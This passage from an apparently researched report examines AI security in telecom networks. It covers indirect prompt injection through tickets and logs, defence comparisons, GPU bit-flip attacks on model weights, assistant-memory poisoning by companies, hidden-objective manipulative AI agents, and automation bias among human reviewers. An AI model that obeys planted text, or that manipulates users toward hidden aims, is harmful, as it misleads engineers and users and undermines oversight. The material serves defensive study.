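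This resembles poisoning, but the model does not change. The operator can end the attack by finding the false ticket and deleting it from the collection. If the operator had fine-tuned the model on that ticket, it might have to retrain the model.

Operators are also developing networks that accept intents, which are requests that state a desired result and leave the details to software. For example, a hospital might ask for a reliable connection for its ambulances. *Towards Resilient and Autonomous Networks* (2026) envisages 6G networks in which operators and business customers state their intents in everyday language, and a single large model underlies all the agents that carry them out. The paper argues that a corrupted model in 5G affects one task, while a weakness in this shared model would affect the whole network.

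*Intent injection attacks are a new worry for AI-native 6G networks* (Markovic, 2026) reports on an early attempt by researchers at the University of Ottawa and Nokia Bell Labs to detect malicious intents. In the attacks they consider, someone has stolen an API key, a code that one program uses to identify itself to another, and slips harmful requests among routine ones. In one case, a request that appears to be a small update to a traffic rule also reduces the logging that would record its effects.

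The researchers wrote 1,100 intents, partly with a language model's help. A filter that looked for 88 suspicious terms caught only about 10% of the malicious ones, although 96% of the intents it flagged were labelled malicious. An earlier detector that judged each request separately caught roughly 50% to 60%.

The new detectors examine up to six consecutive requests, because the timing and order of requests can also reveal an attack. One was trained on labelled examples and caught between 75% and 96% of the sequences that contained a malicious request, depending on how the attacker spaced the malicious requests. The other, trained only on normal activity, did best against three of the four attack patterns but missed about a third of the sequences when malicious requests arrived at a steady pace.

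These tests covered only detection and did not measure how much harm a malicious intent would do to a network. The attack also differs from the prompt injection described so far, because someone with a stolen key can give false orders to a conventional program just as easily. In either system, the orders appear to come from the real customer. Protecting keys and quickly cancelling stolen ones would help with both AI and conventional systems.

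### Marking and filtering suspicious text

If an agent needs to read outsiders' text, the operator can warn the model about it or try to filter out the dangerous parts. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, compared several such defences for a language model that helps a security operations centre. For each test, they generated 200 artificial log entries and added deceptive text to the 120 that recorded attacks. The model, GPT-4o mini, had to classify the entries as harmless or malicious, summarise them or recommend a response.

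The researchers tried four kinds of deceptive text. Simple commands to ignore earlier instructions hardly ever worked, and text disguised as computer code never did. The other two kinds were false claims to speak for the security team and text that imitated the formatting of the system's own reports. The table shows how often these two succeeded in the tasks where they did best, along with the average across all four kinds and all three tasks.

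| Defence | False authority, when sorting | Imitated formatting, when summarising | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Marking the text as untrusted | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
| Marking it and filtering out keywords | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Marking it and restricting the answer | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

The averages understate the risk because they include the text that almost never worked, and a real attacker would choose the kind that works best. Even at an average rate of 11.8%, ten independent attempts would have a 71% chance of at least one success.

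Restricted answers limited the model to a short list, such as "benign", "suspicious" and "malicious". This prevents it from repeating the attacker's words or inventing a new recommendation, but the model can still pick the wrong item because it has already read the false claim. In the sorting task, false authority succeeded more often with restricted answers than with marking alone.

Pandey and Bhujang tested only one small model on artificial logs. Bariah, in *Cybersecurity Awareness Month*, found a similar weakness in TelecomGPT, a language model for the telecom industry. In a test with 25 deceptive prompts, claiming to be a developer got past the model's safeguards. Bariah typed the prompts directly instead of hiding them in a document, but both models accepted a claim of authority they could not check.

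Specialised detectors did poorly against the false explanations in the AIOps study. In the August 2025 version, the researchers ran every line the agent received through one of three detectors. Products from Microsoft and Meta caught none of the malicious lines, and a research detector called DataSentinel caught 15%. None of the three flagged an innocent line. The researchers suggest that the detectors had learned to find commands in ordinary prose that conflict with the model's task, whereas the planted text was part of a log and appeared to help with it.

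New attacks can also make old test results misleading. Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulator from earlier research, which predicted that direct commands would succeed 92% of the time in undefended log sorting, but the real success rate was zero. Tests of defences tend to underestimate how often attacks succeed. In October 2025, a group of AI researchers tested published defences against attackers who studied and adapted to each one. Most of the defences failed, including some that had stopped nearly every attack in their developers' own tests.

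David C similarly warns against products that promise to "stop" prompt injection and against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can always reword the text. He still recommends marking untrusted text, because it makes attacks harder. He also advises operators to record the model's inputs, outputs and tool use, because an attacker will probably need several attempts, and the failed ones may reveal the attack before one succeeds.

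*NetInjectBench* (2026) is a benchmark for indirect prompt injection against language-model agents that use software tools to manage networks. This setting is closer to an operator's situation than a hotel-booking service is, but a benchmark's fixed set of attacks cannot represent an attacker who adapts.

### Limiting what a model can do after reading

Other defences use conventional software to limit the consequences if the model is misled. David C passes on a rule from the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a language model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent that has read a subscriber's ticket could then do only what the subscriber could do, so it could not power down a mast.

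The rule is very close to Biba's low-water-mark policy and has the same drawback. An agent that must read tickets to repair the network would lose the permissions it needs for the repair.

Some newer designs try to avoid this by separating deciding what to do from reading untrusted text. David C describes a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on the subject. In their design, one language model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. Another model reads the untrusted text but cannot use any tools. Conventional software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that break the rules.

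Suppose an engineer asks the system to find the mast named in a ticket, read its backhaul counter and report the figure. The plan fixes those steps before any model reads the ticket, so a malicious ticket could not add a step that powers the mast down. It could still name the wrong mast, and the engineer might then get a misleading figure.

A later paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, also from 2025, describes several designs for different situations. In the most restrictive one, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. This design gives strong protection but would be of little use for diagnosing an unfamiliar fault.

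Pasquini and colleagues object to Debenedetti and colleagues' design, and to similar ones, because a plan written in advance may not fit an investigation. An engineer investigating a fault, for example, decides what to examine next based on what the last log showed. The objection is convincing for open-ended investigations but weaker for routine work, such as looking up a counter or sending a ticket to the right team. An operator could use a different design for each.

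Choosing from approved actions does not make the choice correct, either. *SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 139 groups of studies on software that interprets requests to a network. It distinguishes systems that select from a list, those that generate new settings and those that calculate an answer with fixed rules. A selected answer can have the right form but demand more capacity than the network has, and sometimes the list contains no good answer. A separate program must therefore check that the action is possible, much as the backhaul limit constrains powering down the mast.

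An operator can also split the search for a fault's cause into recorded stages, as in the four-stage system described in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. If the diagnosis is wrong, engineers can see which stage failed and restart from there. This would help them find the log entry that misled the agent, but it does not prevent an attack.

*LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN* (2026) strictly limits what a language model can do in a radio network. The model can assess the network's behaviour, request more evidence or propose a change to the operator, but it cannot change any settings itself. Conventional software makes the change, and only after a person has explicitly approved it.

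An attacker also has to get a false proposal past that person. In the AIOps study, the agents sometimes made this easier by adding accurate details to the attacker's explanation. In one case, an agent looked up the exact version of the web server, which the attacker had not known, and included it in its diagnosis. Pasquini and colleagues warn that such details make a harmful fix more believable to the engineer who reviews it.

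## Altered outputs and the people who act on them

In output manipulation, someone changes a system's result before or as it reaches the decision-maker. The inputs may be correct. Suppose the mast's sector counters read 40 and 30. The power-saving program adds them correctly and recommends leaving the mast on, but an intruder changes the recommendation to "power down" before it appears on the engineer's screen. Checking the counters will not reveal the attack, because they are correct.

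### False readings in the control room

Security specialists call the conventional form of this attack manipulation of view. *Manipulation of View* (2020), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes attackers who alter the information that equipment reports to its operators, either briefly or for a long time. The equipment's actual state may then be very different from what the screen shows, and the operators may send commands that cause a breakdown.

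The best-known case is Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), an analysis for the security company Symantec, concludes that the malware's final goal was to reprogram the small industrial computers that control machinery and to hide the changes from the equipment's operators.

Stuxnet's code placed itself between the sensors and the plant's normal control program. At first it passed every signal on unchanged and waited for a particular combination of plant conditions. It then recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop while it took over the machinery. The normal control program kept running on the replayed values, and the control-room screens and automatic alarms received them too, so everything appeared normal.

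The replayed values were false input to the control program and false output to the staff, although the sensors had measured correctly. A signature from the controller would not have exposed the replay, because the malicious code ran inside the controller and could have made it sign old values as new. To detect the replay, the staff would have needed readings that the sensors had signed and dated, or measurements that did not pass through the controller.

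Industroyer, another piece of malware in the MITRE entry, could report a problem that did not exist, whereas Stuxnet hid a real one. It could send a status code that the target systems read as "value out of limits", which misled operators about the state of a power grid's protective relays. In a telecom network, an attack like Stuxnet might show a failed mast as working, and one like Industroyer might send a repair crew to a mast that is fine.

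### Changing the numbers inside a model

An attacker can also make an AI application produce false output by changing the model's weights after training, even if the training data and current readings are accurate. Van der Vorst and colleagues list this among the weaknesses that AI adds to those of ordinary information systems. Any engineer can recognise the error if an intruder changes a power-saving threshold from 50 to 500, but hardly anyone could spot one wrong weight among millions.

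*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that an attacker can do this without permission to open the model. The attack uses Rowhammer on the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models. In Rowhammer, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that electrical disturbance flips a bit in a neighbouring row from 0 to 1 or back. The attacker only needs to run an ordinary program on a GPU that the victim also uses, as can happen when customers share rented hardware. In the paper's demonstration, a single flipped bit cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

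One bit can do so much damage because of the way computers store fractions. A common format uses 16 bits for each weight, and five of them set its scale as a power of two. Flipping the highest of the five turns 0.25 into 16,384. The model described earlier multiplies 100 readings by their weights and keeps the mast on if the total is above 2.0. If one weight changes from −0.25 to −16,384 and the sector it applies to is using 1% of its capacity, the total falls by about 164, and the mast powers down however busy the other sectors are.

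An operator would soon notice a model that is almost always wrong. An attacker who wanted to change only one kind of decision would have to flip a particular bit, and Rowhammer gives little choice over which bits flip. *GPUHammer* reports at most eight flips across the four sections of memory that the researchers attacked.

Nvidia, the GPU's maker, advised owners to switch on error correction, which detects and repairs flipped bits. In 2026, University of Toronto researchers also defeated that protection. Their attack worked on four workstation cards with error correction on and gave an ordinary program full control of the computer, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. Nvidia issued a security notice on 21 August.

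The danger is limited so far. In tests of other GPUs from cloud providers, *GPUThor* (2026) found flipped bits only in a few related models with one type of memory. The researchers attacked error-corrected memory only on their own machines. However, they found a cloud provider that had left error correction off, so the older, easier attack may still work in some places.

### Planted memories and skewed advice

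An attacker can make a language model's summary or recommendation false by editing the finished text, or by misleading the model through indirect prompt injection as it writes. An engineer who reads "no action needed" cannot tell the two apart. In one documented case, advertisers tried to skew recommendations in bulk through the memory that many AI assistants now keep between conversations.

An AI assistant's memory saves users from repeating their preferences. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to add favourable entries about themselves to this memory. A company's website offers a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this, it may favour the company in later conversations on other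 topics.

Microsoft's researchers checked links in e-mail traffic for 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, not criminal hackers, and one sold security products. Free software for making such buttons helps explain how quickly the practice spread.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many changed a decision. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and some previously reported behaviours no longer worked. Still, the method would suit a dishonest supplier of network equipment. An engineer who clicked a button on a supplier's blog in March might ask the assistant in June to compare antennas, and would have no reason to connect the two. This is easier to fix than a poisoned model, because the user can usually delete the entry from the list of saved memories.

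### When one system's output is another's input

A false output can do more harm if other systems rely on it. In a scenario by van der Vorst and colleagues, base stations switch off one after another because phones no longer arrive from neighbouring stations. For example, six masts, A to F, could form a ring around a town. Each carries 36 Mbit/s from phones that stay in its area and 12 Mbit/s from phones that arrive from each of its two neighbours, for a total of 60 Mbit/s. Each powers down if its traffic falls below 50 Mbit/s. An attacker alters the output for mast A only.

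| Step | Masts that power down | Traffic measured at each | Was the measurement correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 60 | Yes, but the attacker changed the output |
| 2 | B and F | 48 | Yes |
| 3 | C and E | 48 | Yes |
| 4 | D | 36 | Yes |

The attacker falsified one decision out of six. The other five masts measured their traffic correctly and followed their rule, so an investigator who checked them one at a time would find no fault. Nothing in the chain depends on AI, so the rule could be a line of ordinary code. The failure would have stopped at A if a further rule had barred any mast from powering down while its neighbour was off.

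Van der Vorst and colleagues give another example of a mistake spreading from one system to the next, which they compare to an oil slick. A base station wrongly strengthens its signal in one direction. The next station measures that signal, adjusts its own settings to suit and makes a similar error, which the station after that detects. A system can also reproduce its own errors if its outputs end up in its training data. If a ticket-sorting model sends power faults to the radio team and nobody corrects the label, the next version will learn to send them there too.

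### Why people accept wrong advice

A person who reviews each output could interrupt such a chain, but may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. This bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, like an engineer who approves powering down a busy mast. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Stuxnet made errors of omission more likely by showing operators normal readings.

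The problem is older than AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research on aviation and monitoring tasks in which people made both kinds of mistake with conventional automation.

Attention also declines over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Van der Vorst and colleagues warn that this decline, like growing trust, makes people less likely to notice errors. Reliable systems may make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An attacker therefore has a reason to wait, because a false recommendation is most likely to go unnoticed after months of good ones.

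### How often people follow wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues measured errors of commission among 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They gave an answer, received a recommendation from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

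In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the AI's advice, the estimated chance of following wrong advice was 8.3% for a cadet and 18.2% for a member of the public. Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot prove it, because the cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years later.

Whether the advice seemed to come from a machine or a person made little difference. Counting right and wrong advice together, cadets changed their answer in 6.5% of cases after AI advice and 6.1% after a human analyst's, while the public did so in 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. But telling cadets that the adviser had undergone extensive testing raised their rate from 4.6% to 8.5%. An attacker who controls the screen could presumably add such a claim.

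Radiologists did much worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment as the clearest estimate of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

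| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The radiologists and the cadets may have differed partly because the cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. Rating a mammogram also takes finer judgement than comparing an aircraft with a chart.

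*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of tissue samples, gives a lower figure. Medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they dropped a correct judgement because of wrong advice. In only 29 did they correct a mistake because of good advice. The 560 include cases in which the AI was right, so the chance of following wrong advice must have been higher than 7%. Under time pressure, experts did not drop correct judgements more often, but the estimates they changed to were further from the truth.

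Evidence suggests that laboratory studies exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares 13 studies, of which nine found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine had hired online workers for tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did work that matched their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. The radiologists are an exception, since reading mammograms is their job. Network engineers reviewing faults in their own network should do better than online workers, but they may not be immune.

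### Explanations, training and warnings

An explanation should give the reviewer something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians questions about skin disease. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI's answer with links to its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answer.

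The AI raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 wrong answers corrected and 23 right ones made wrong. The problem cases were the 48 in which the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it.

The numbers are small, and the supportive sources were not randomly assigned, so harder questions may account for part of the difference. The pattern is still worrying for an operator whose AI system cites old tickets, because an attacker who plants a false repair instruction in a ticket also supplies the source that appears to confirm it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites research that supports this concern, finding that explanations do not reliably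 reduce automation bias and that people defer to a system more when its answer is harder to verify.

General training in AI does not remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Those who received answers with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received answers without them.

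Specific warnings have worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases, and ChatGPT's advice contained a serious error in three of them. Half the physicians were told how accurate ChatGPT was in general and saw a red, amber or green light for each answer, based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The traffic light is also an output, so it protects the reviewer only if the attacker cannot change it too.

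Another way to limit harm from bad advice is to withhold advice when the model is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm but increased false negatives, when clinicians missed something that was there. For a telecom operator, a missed fault may be the more serious mistake. The method also offers little protection from an attacker who can make a false answer look confident.

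### Advice designed to mislead

In most of these experiments, the advice was wrong but was not designed to persuade. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and Liu, 2025) tested AI agents with a hidden aim. Its 233 participants discussed financial or emotional decisions with either a neutral agent or a manipulative one. In the financial decisions, 62.3% of those with the manipulative agent shifted towards a harmful option, compared with 35.8% with the neutral agent. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. A third agent, given established psychological tactics, was no more effective than the ordinary manipulative one, so an attacker does not need to know any psychology.

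A live warning can counter much of this. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that labelled manipulative tactics, such as flattery or false authority, as they appeared, and explained what the model might be trying to achieve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than other participants' beliefs did.

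In an earlier test with 12 people, participants read short warning labels directly under a message but largely ignored a detailed panel beside the conversation, which some found overwhelming. Engineers in an operations centre already have several screens of alarms and would probably ignore such a panel too.

Smith and colleagues measured beliefs, not actions. Every participant faced a manipulative model, so the experiment cannot show how often such warnings would turn people against honest advice. Fault reports also leave less room for flattery than personal advice does, and a false diagnosis that cites a real log entry may contain no manipulative language for the interface to label.

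### When a person is a real safeguard

Having a person approve each decision, as is often promised in response to worries about automation, works only if that person has independent information, enough time, the skill to judge and the authority to refuse.

Independent information matters most against an attacker. If the screen shows false sector readings and there is nothing else to check, even the most careful engineer will approve the shutdown, and a second engineer looking at the same screen won't help. Even a junior employee can spot the error with access to a backhaul reading that arrives by another route.

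At a minute each, reviewing the 30,000 antenna adjustments that T-Mobile's network made in one storm would take 500 hours, and a minute may not be long enough to find a cleverly altered one. The effort needed to correct an output also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to fix a wrong one when fixing it took extra work. If an engineer can approve a shutdown with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, the form will cause some bad approvals.

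The mammogram results show that skill in the task helps but is not enough. If an operator automates the handling of routine faults, its engineers may also lose the practice they need to recognise unusual ones.

Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation may instruct staff, through its procedures, to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting mistakes are the organisation's fault, and training staff about automation bias will not prevent them. An engineer whose manager counts every rejected shutdown as wasted electricity is under similar pressure to accept the system's recommendations.

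People can also overrule a system that is right. In 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Human review can also introduce errors in network operations, where a tired engineer who cancels a necessary repair at 4 a.m. may cause the outage that the repair was meant to prevent.

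The results are encouraging where the conditions do hold. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested an agent that the company sells to help security analysts sort e-mails that users have reported as suspicious. Analysts with the agent improved the accuracy of their verdicts by 77% compared with a control group. They also spent 53% more time on malicious e-mails, rather than simply approving the agent's verdict when it called an e-mail malicious. This result does not show whether analysts would catch a dangerous e-mail that the agent had called harmless, which is the error an attacker would prefer.

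These analysts had much of what a reviewer needs. They could read the e-mail themselves, knew what an attack looks like and were free to disagree. An engineer deciding whether to install new software across the core network is in a similar position, because the decision is rare and can usually wait an hour. But a person can only watch as antennas are adjusted in a storm, so hard limits in conventional software are likely to protect the network better than a human reviewer.

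The division of work between the AI and the analyst also matters. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a security operations centre, where staff spent much of their time collecting evidence about each alert from several systems. The assistant took over this task and drafted a report, and the analyst made the decision. In the last four months of the study, experienced analysts could choose to use the assistant after they were briefed to treat its output as support, not as authoritative.

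This arrangement saves time and keeps skill and authority with the analyst. Its weakness is that the assistant now selects the evidence the analyst would use to check it, so the check is less independent. Analysts could restore some independence by writing down their first impression before reading the draft, as the cadets did, and by opening at least one of the original systems themselves.

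## Is securing AI the same as securing information?

Many attacks on telecom decisions work as well on a ten-line script as on a neural network. An intruder who edits the stored readings can switch off the mast whether it follows a fixed threshold or a learned forecast. An operator could therefore ask whether AI needs its own security measures, or whether the usual protections for data, software and networks already cover it.

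In a short passage on cyber security, Van der Vorst and colleagues stress that AI applications are information systems and face the same threats to confidentiality, integrity and availability as any other. They add that many of the risks on a published list of AI weaknesses already existed in telecom systems without AI, and that some also apply to human decision-makers.

### The argument for continuity

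The study does not set out the argument behind this passage step by step. A reconstruction would have three premises:

1. An AI application is an information system.
2. To manipulate an information system, an attacker needs access to its data, to its program or model, or to the equipment it runs on.
3. Information security controls who has that access.

People could draw a weak or a strong conclusion from this. The weak one is that AI needs ordinary information security, so the mast's forecasting program is unsafe if an intruder can edit the counter database. The strong one is that AI needs only ordinary information security, so the program is safe once no intruder can get at the database, the model or the computers. The strong conclusion would save an operator a lot of money, and a hurried reader could think the Dialogic passage supports it.

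In the same passage, Van der Vorst and colleagues include a table of 14 weaknesses that they consider new with AI, so they do not hold the strong view. These weaknesses include poisoning, evasion, secretly altered weights, a manipulated test set and personal data that a model retains from its training. The table probably overstates the novelty, because five of the entries concern bugs, backdoors or shared cloud computers, which also threaten an operator that runs its billing software in a rented data centre.

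Their table draws on the analysis by Berghoff and colleagues, who divide the weaknesses more sharply. They regard many as variants of general IT security problems and only two types of attack, poisoning and evasion, as specific to AI. They still reject the strong conclusion, arguing that operators have to combine classical measures with AI-specific ones and that defences inside the AI system are a last line that other measures should reinforce. They wrote in 2020, before language-model agents made prompt injection a practical problem, so a current list of AI-specific attacks would be longer.

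### Why ordinary security comes first

Strong evidence supports the weak conclusion. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a study from the US research centre Sandia National Laboratories, Smith and Ingram (2025) argue that attackers who can get into a system often find an ordinary cyber attack more practical than a mathematical one.

In late 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to a public software library under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI. The standard installation program gave priority to the public copy, which then collected usernames and system files from the computers that installed it. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Their file format can run hidden code when someone opens the file. Researchers were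 still finding such models a year later, although developers had added protections. Neither attack required any knowledge of how a model learns.

Berghoff and colleagues explain the pattern by the effort each attack takes. If editing the counter database takes less effort than feeding a model false readings for months, a sensible attacker will edit the database. Once the operator has secured the database, the attacker will compare the options again and may turn to the model. This is a reason to put ordinary security first, but also to expect that it will not be enough by itself.

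### Access that an operator cannot refuse

Whether an attacker needs access depends on what "access" means. Security staff often use the word to mean unauthorized access, such as a login with a stolen password, and an attacker doesn't always need that. The attacker in the AIOps study needed no password. A customer can submit a misleading ticket through the normal ticket form, and a phone can report a false signal strength through the channel meant for those reports.

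"Access" could instead mean any way of influencing a system's data, including the right to file a ticket. The claim is then true, but information security does not control all such access, because the operator has to leave some of it open. A network that refused all tickets and measurement reports would be safe from false ones, but could not hand over calls properly or learn of many faults. The strong conclusion does not follow, because no single sense of "access" makes both premises true.

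Someone who sees AI security as a continuation of information security can reply that conventional systems have always accepted authentic messages with false content. A base station accepts a phone's report about a false station, and an older network accepts an SS7 message about where a customer is travelling. Information security has also always covered more than access. If it includes checking what arrives through an open channel, as it did for Clark and Wilson, it covers tickets and phone reports too.

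The reply shows that open channels are an old problem, but the checks are much weaker for some AI applications. A program can reject a physically impossible signal strength, and a parameterised query prevents a mast's name from running as a command. Nobody can write a rule that identifies every sentence in a ticket that will mislead a language model, since a harmful sentence may look like a helpful description of the fault. The same ticket might also fool a human dispatcher, but copies of one model share the same weaknesses in a way that an operator's dispatchers do not, so an attacker who finds a sentence that works can use it repeatedly.

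Poisoning and evasion, the two attacks that Berghoff and colleagues call specific to AI, also work on some conventional systems. Poisoning works on a one-line traffic baseline, and evasion works on a weighted sum that an engineer wrote. A system is exposed to poisoning if it derives part of its rule from data that others can influence, and it is especially exposed to evasion if it adds up many small inputs. Most AI applications have both properties, and some conventional systems have at least one.

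### Flaws that are hard to see and slow to repair

The argument from access leaves out that an operator also has to recover when its protection fails. If someone changes the mast's threshold, an engineer can correct it and test the rule within minutes. Testing it with traffic of 49, 50 and 51 Mbit/s would show whether it switches at the right point.

Testing a learned model is much harder. Berghoff and colleagues give the example of LeNet-5, a small model that recognises handwritten digits. Its input is a picture of 28 by 28 pixels at 8 bits each, or 6,272 bits in all. There are 2⁶²⁷² possible pictures, a number with 1,889 digits, so no test can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Reading the model's roughly 60,000 parameters does not help much either, because they are not written as rules the way program code is. Berghoff and colleagues concluded that people can essentially detect an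 attack on such a model only through the model's wrong behaviour, which may be hard to notice.

Repair is slow for a related reason. Van der Vorst and colleagues list this as one of the new weaknesses, because a fault in an AI system is difficult to correct without retraining, and the system may be out of service for unacceptably long in the meantime. Berghoff and colleagues add that a security test is valid only for the model version that was tested. If a model keeps learning from new data, the operator has to keep repeating the tests, possibly at high cost.

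The US standards institute NIST has been adapting its general advice to such problems. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI and supports a shift to continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 400 people about responding to AI failures and attacks. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a September 2026 executive order requires US federal agencies to write instead of "AI".) One resulting task is to update NIST's existing guidelines for responding to cyber incidents. NIST also plans further guidance for the companies that develop models.

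Here too, AI differs from conventional systems only in degree. Operators have tolerated the weakness in SS7 for decades. Some old programs are so long and badly documented that few people understand them. Monitoring and updating are also routine for conventional software.

Not every AI application has to be unreadable. Berghoff and colleagues recommend using the least complex model that does the job well enough. They cite research on tabular data, from fields such as health care and finance, in which decision trees and lists of rules usually performed better than complex models. Traffic counters also produce tabular data, so an operator might forecast a mast's load with a model that its engineers can read, and accept an unreadable one only for tasks such as interpreting tickets.

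### Limits that work on any system

Operators can limit what a system may do without knowing how it works inside. For example, a rule against powering down a mast while its backhaul link is busy has the same effect whether the command comes from a script, a poisoned neural network, a manipulated language model or an engineer who has made a mistake.

In their risk model, Van der Vorst and colleagues score an AI application on how independently it learns and acts, how predictable it is, how much it can change in the network, and how central its position is. An operator could score a conventional program on the last two in the same way. A model that can adjust only one setting on one base station can do little damage, however badly an attacker has corrupted it.

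This is the best argument for treating AI like any other system, but it does not establish the strong conclusion. Limits cap the damage from wrong decisions but do not make the decisions correct. The limit on the backhaul link would not stop an attacker from keeping an empty mast running all night, and no such limit would reveal that a ticket-sorting model sends one customer's complaints to the wrong team. Limits are also harder to write for systems with broader tasks. One rule may be enough for powering down a mast, but an agent that can reconfigure the whole core network would need rules for a huge number of combinations.

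### Attempts to measure the overlap

A security control is a technical or organisational safeguard, such as a password rule or a backup. NIST publishes a catalogue of controls, and US federal agencies choose the ones they need from it. If the existing catalogue also covers the threats to AI, that supports continuity between securing AI and securing information.

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation MITRE, compares securing AI with securing information. It divides an AI system into four elements: its environment (such as networks and storage), software platform, models and data. It then lists 40 threats, selects controls from the catalogue for the elements each threat affects, and describes the risk that would remain.

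They ended up with 100 controls and labelled 85 of them as belonging to at least one of NIST's baselines, the standard sets of controls for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. An organisation that follows the moderate baseline should already have 78 of the 100. The 15 controls outside the baselines include digitally signed software components and records of where components came from.

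The overlap looks much smaller from the attacker's side. MITRE keeps two catalogues of attack techniques, ATLAS for attacks against AI and ATT&CK for attacks in general. Kressel and colleagues list 52 ATLAS techniques and mark only 12 as common to both catalogues, including phishing and the use of valid accounts.

| What they counted | Total | Already standard or shared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
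| Controls relevant to AI | 100 | 85 in a NIST baseline | 85% |
| Techniques for attacking AI | 52 | 12 also in the general catalogue | 23% |

MITRE created ATLAS to collect attacks on AI, so it leaves out many ordinary ones. The controls all came from an existing catalogue, so the method could not reveal a control that the catalogue lacks. The results therefore do not show that 85% of AI security is ordinary security, or that 77% of the attacks are new. They also do not show that the controls work against the threats they were chosen for.

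The descriptions of remaining risk are more useful for judging whether ordinary controls are sufficient. Kressel and colleagues expect little risk to remain from attacks on the power supply if an organisation plans properly. For physical tampering, they consider the remaining risk the same with and without AI. For indirect prompt injection, they chose six controls, including limited permissions and input checks, but they warn that malicious text can come from any source the organisation does not control. They also call evasion through crafted inputs "difficult to prevent". These are expert judgements rather than test results, but they are consistent with the objection about open channels. Some of the remaining risks also exist in systems without AI, though, where access controls, for example, do just as little against insiders.

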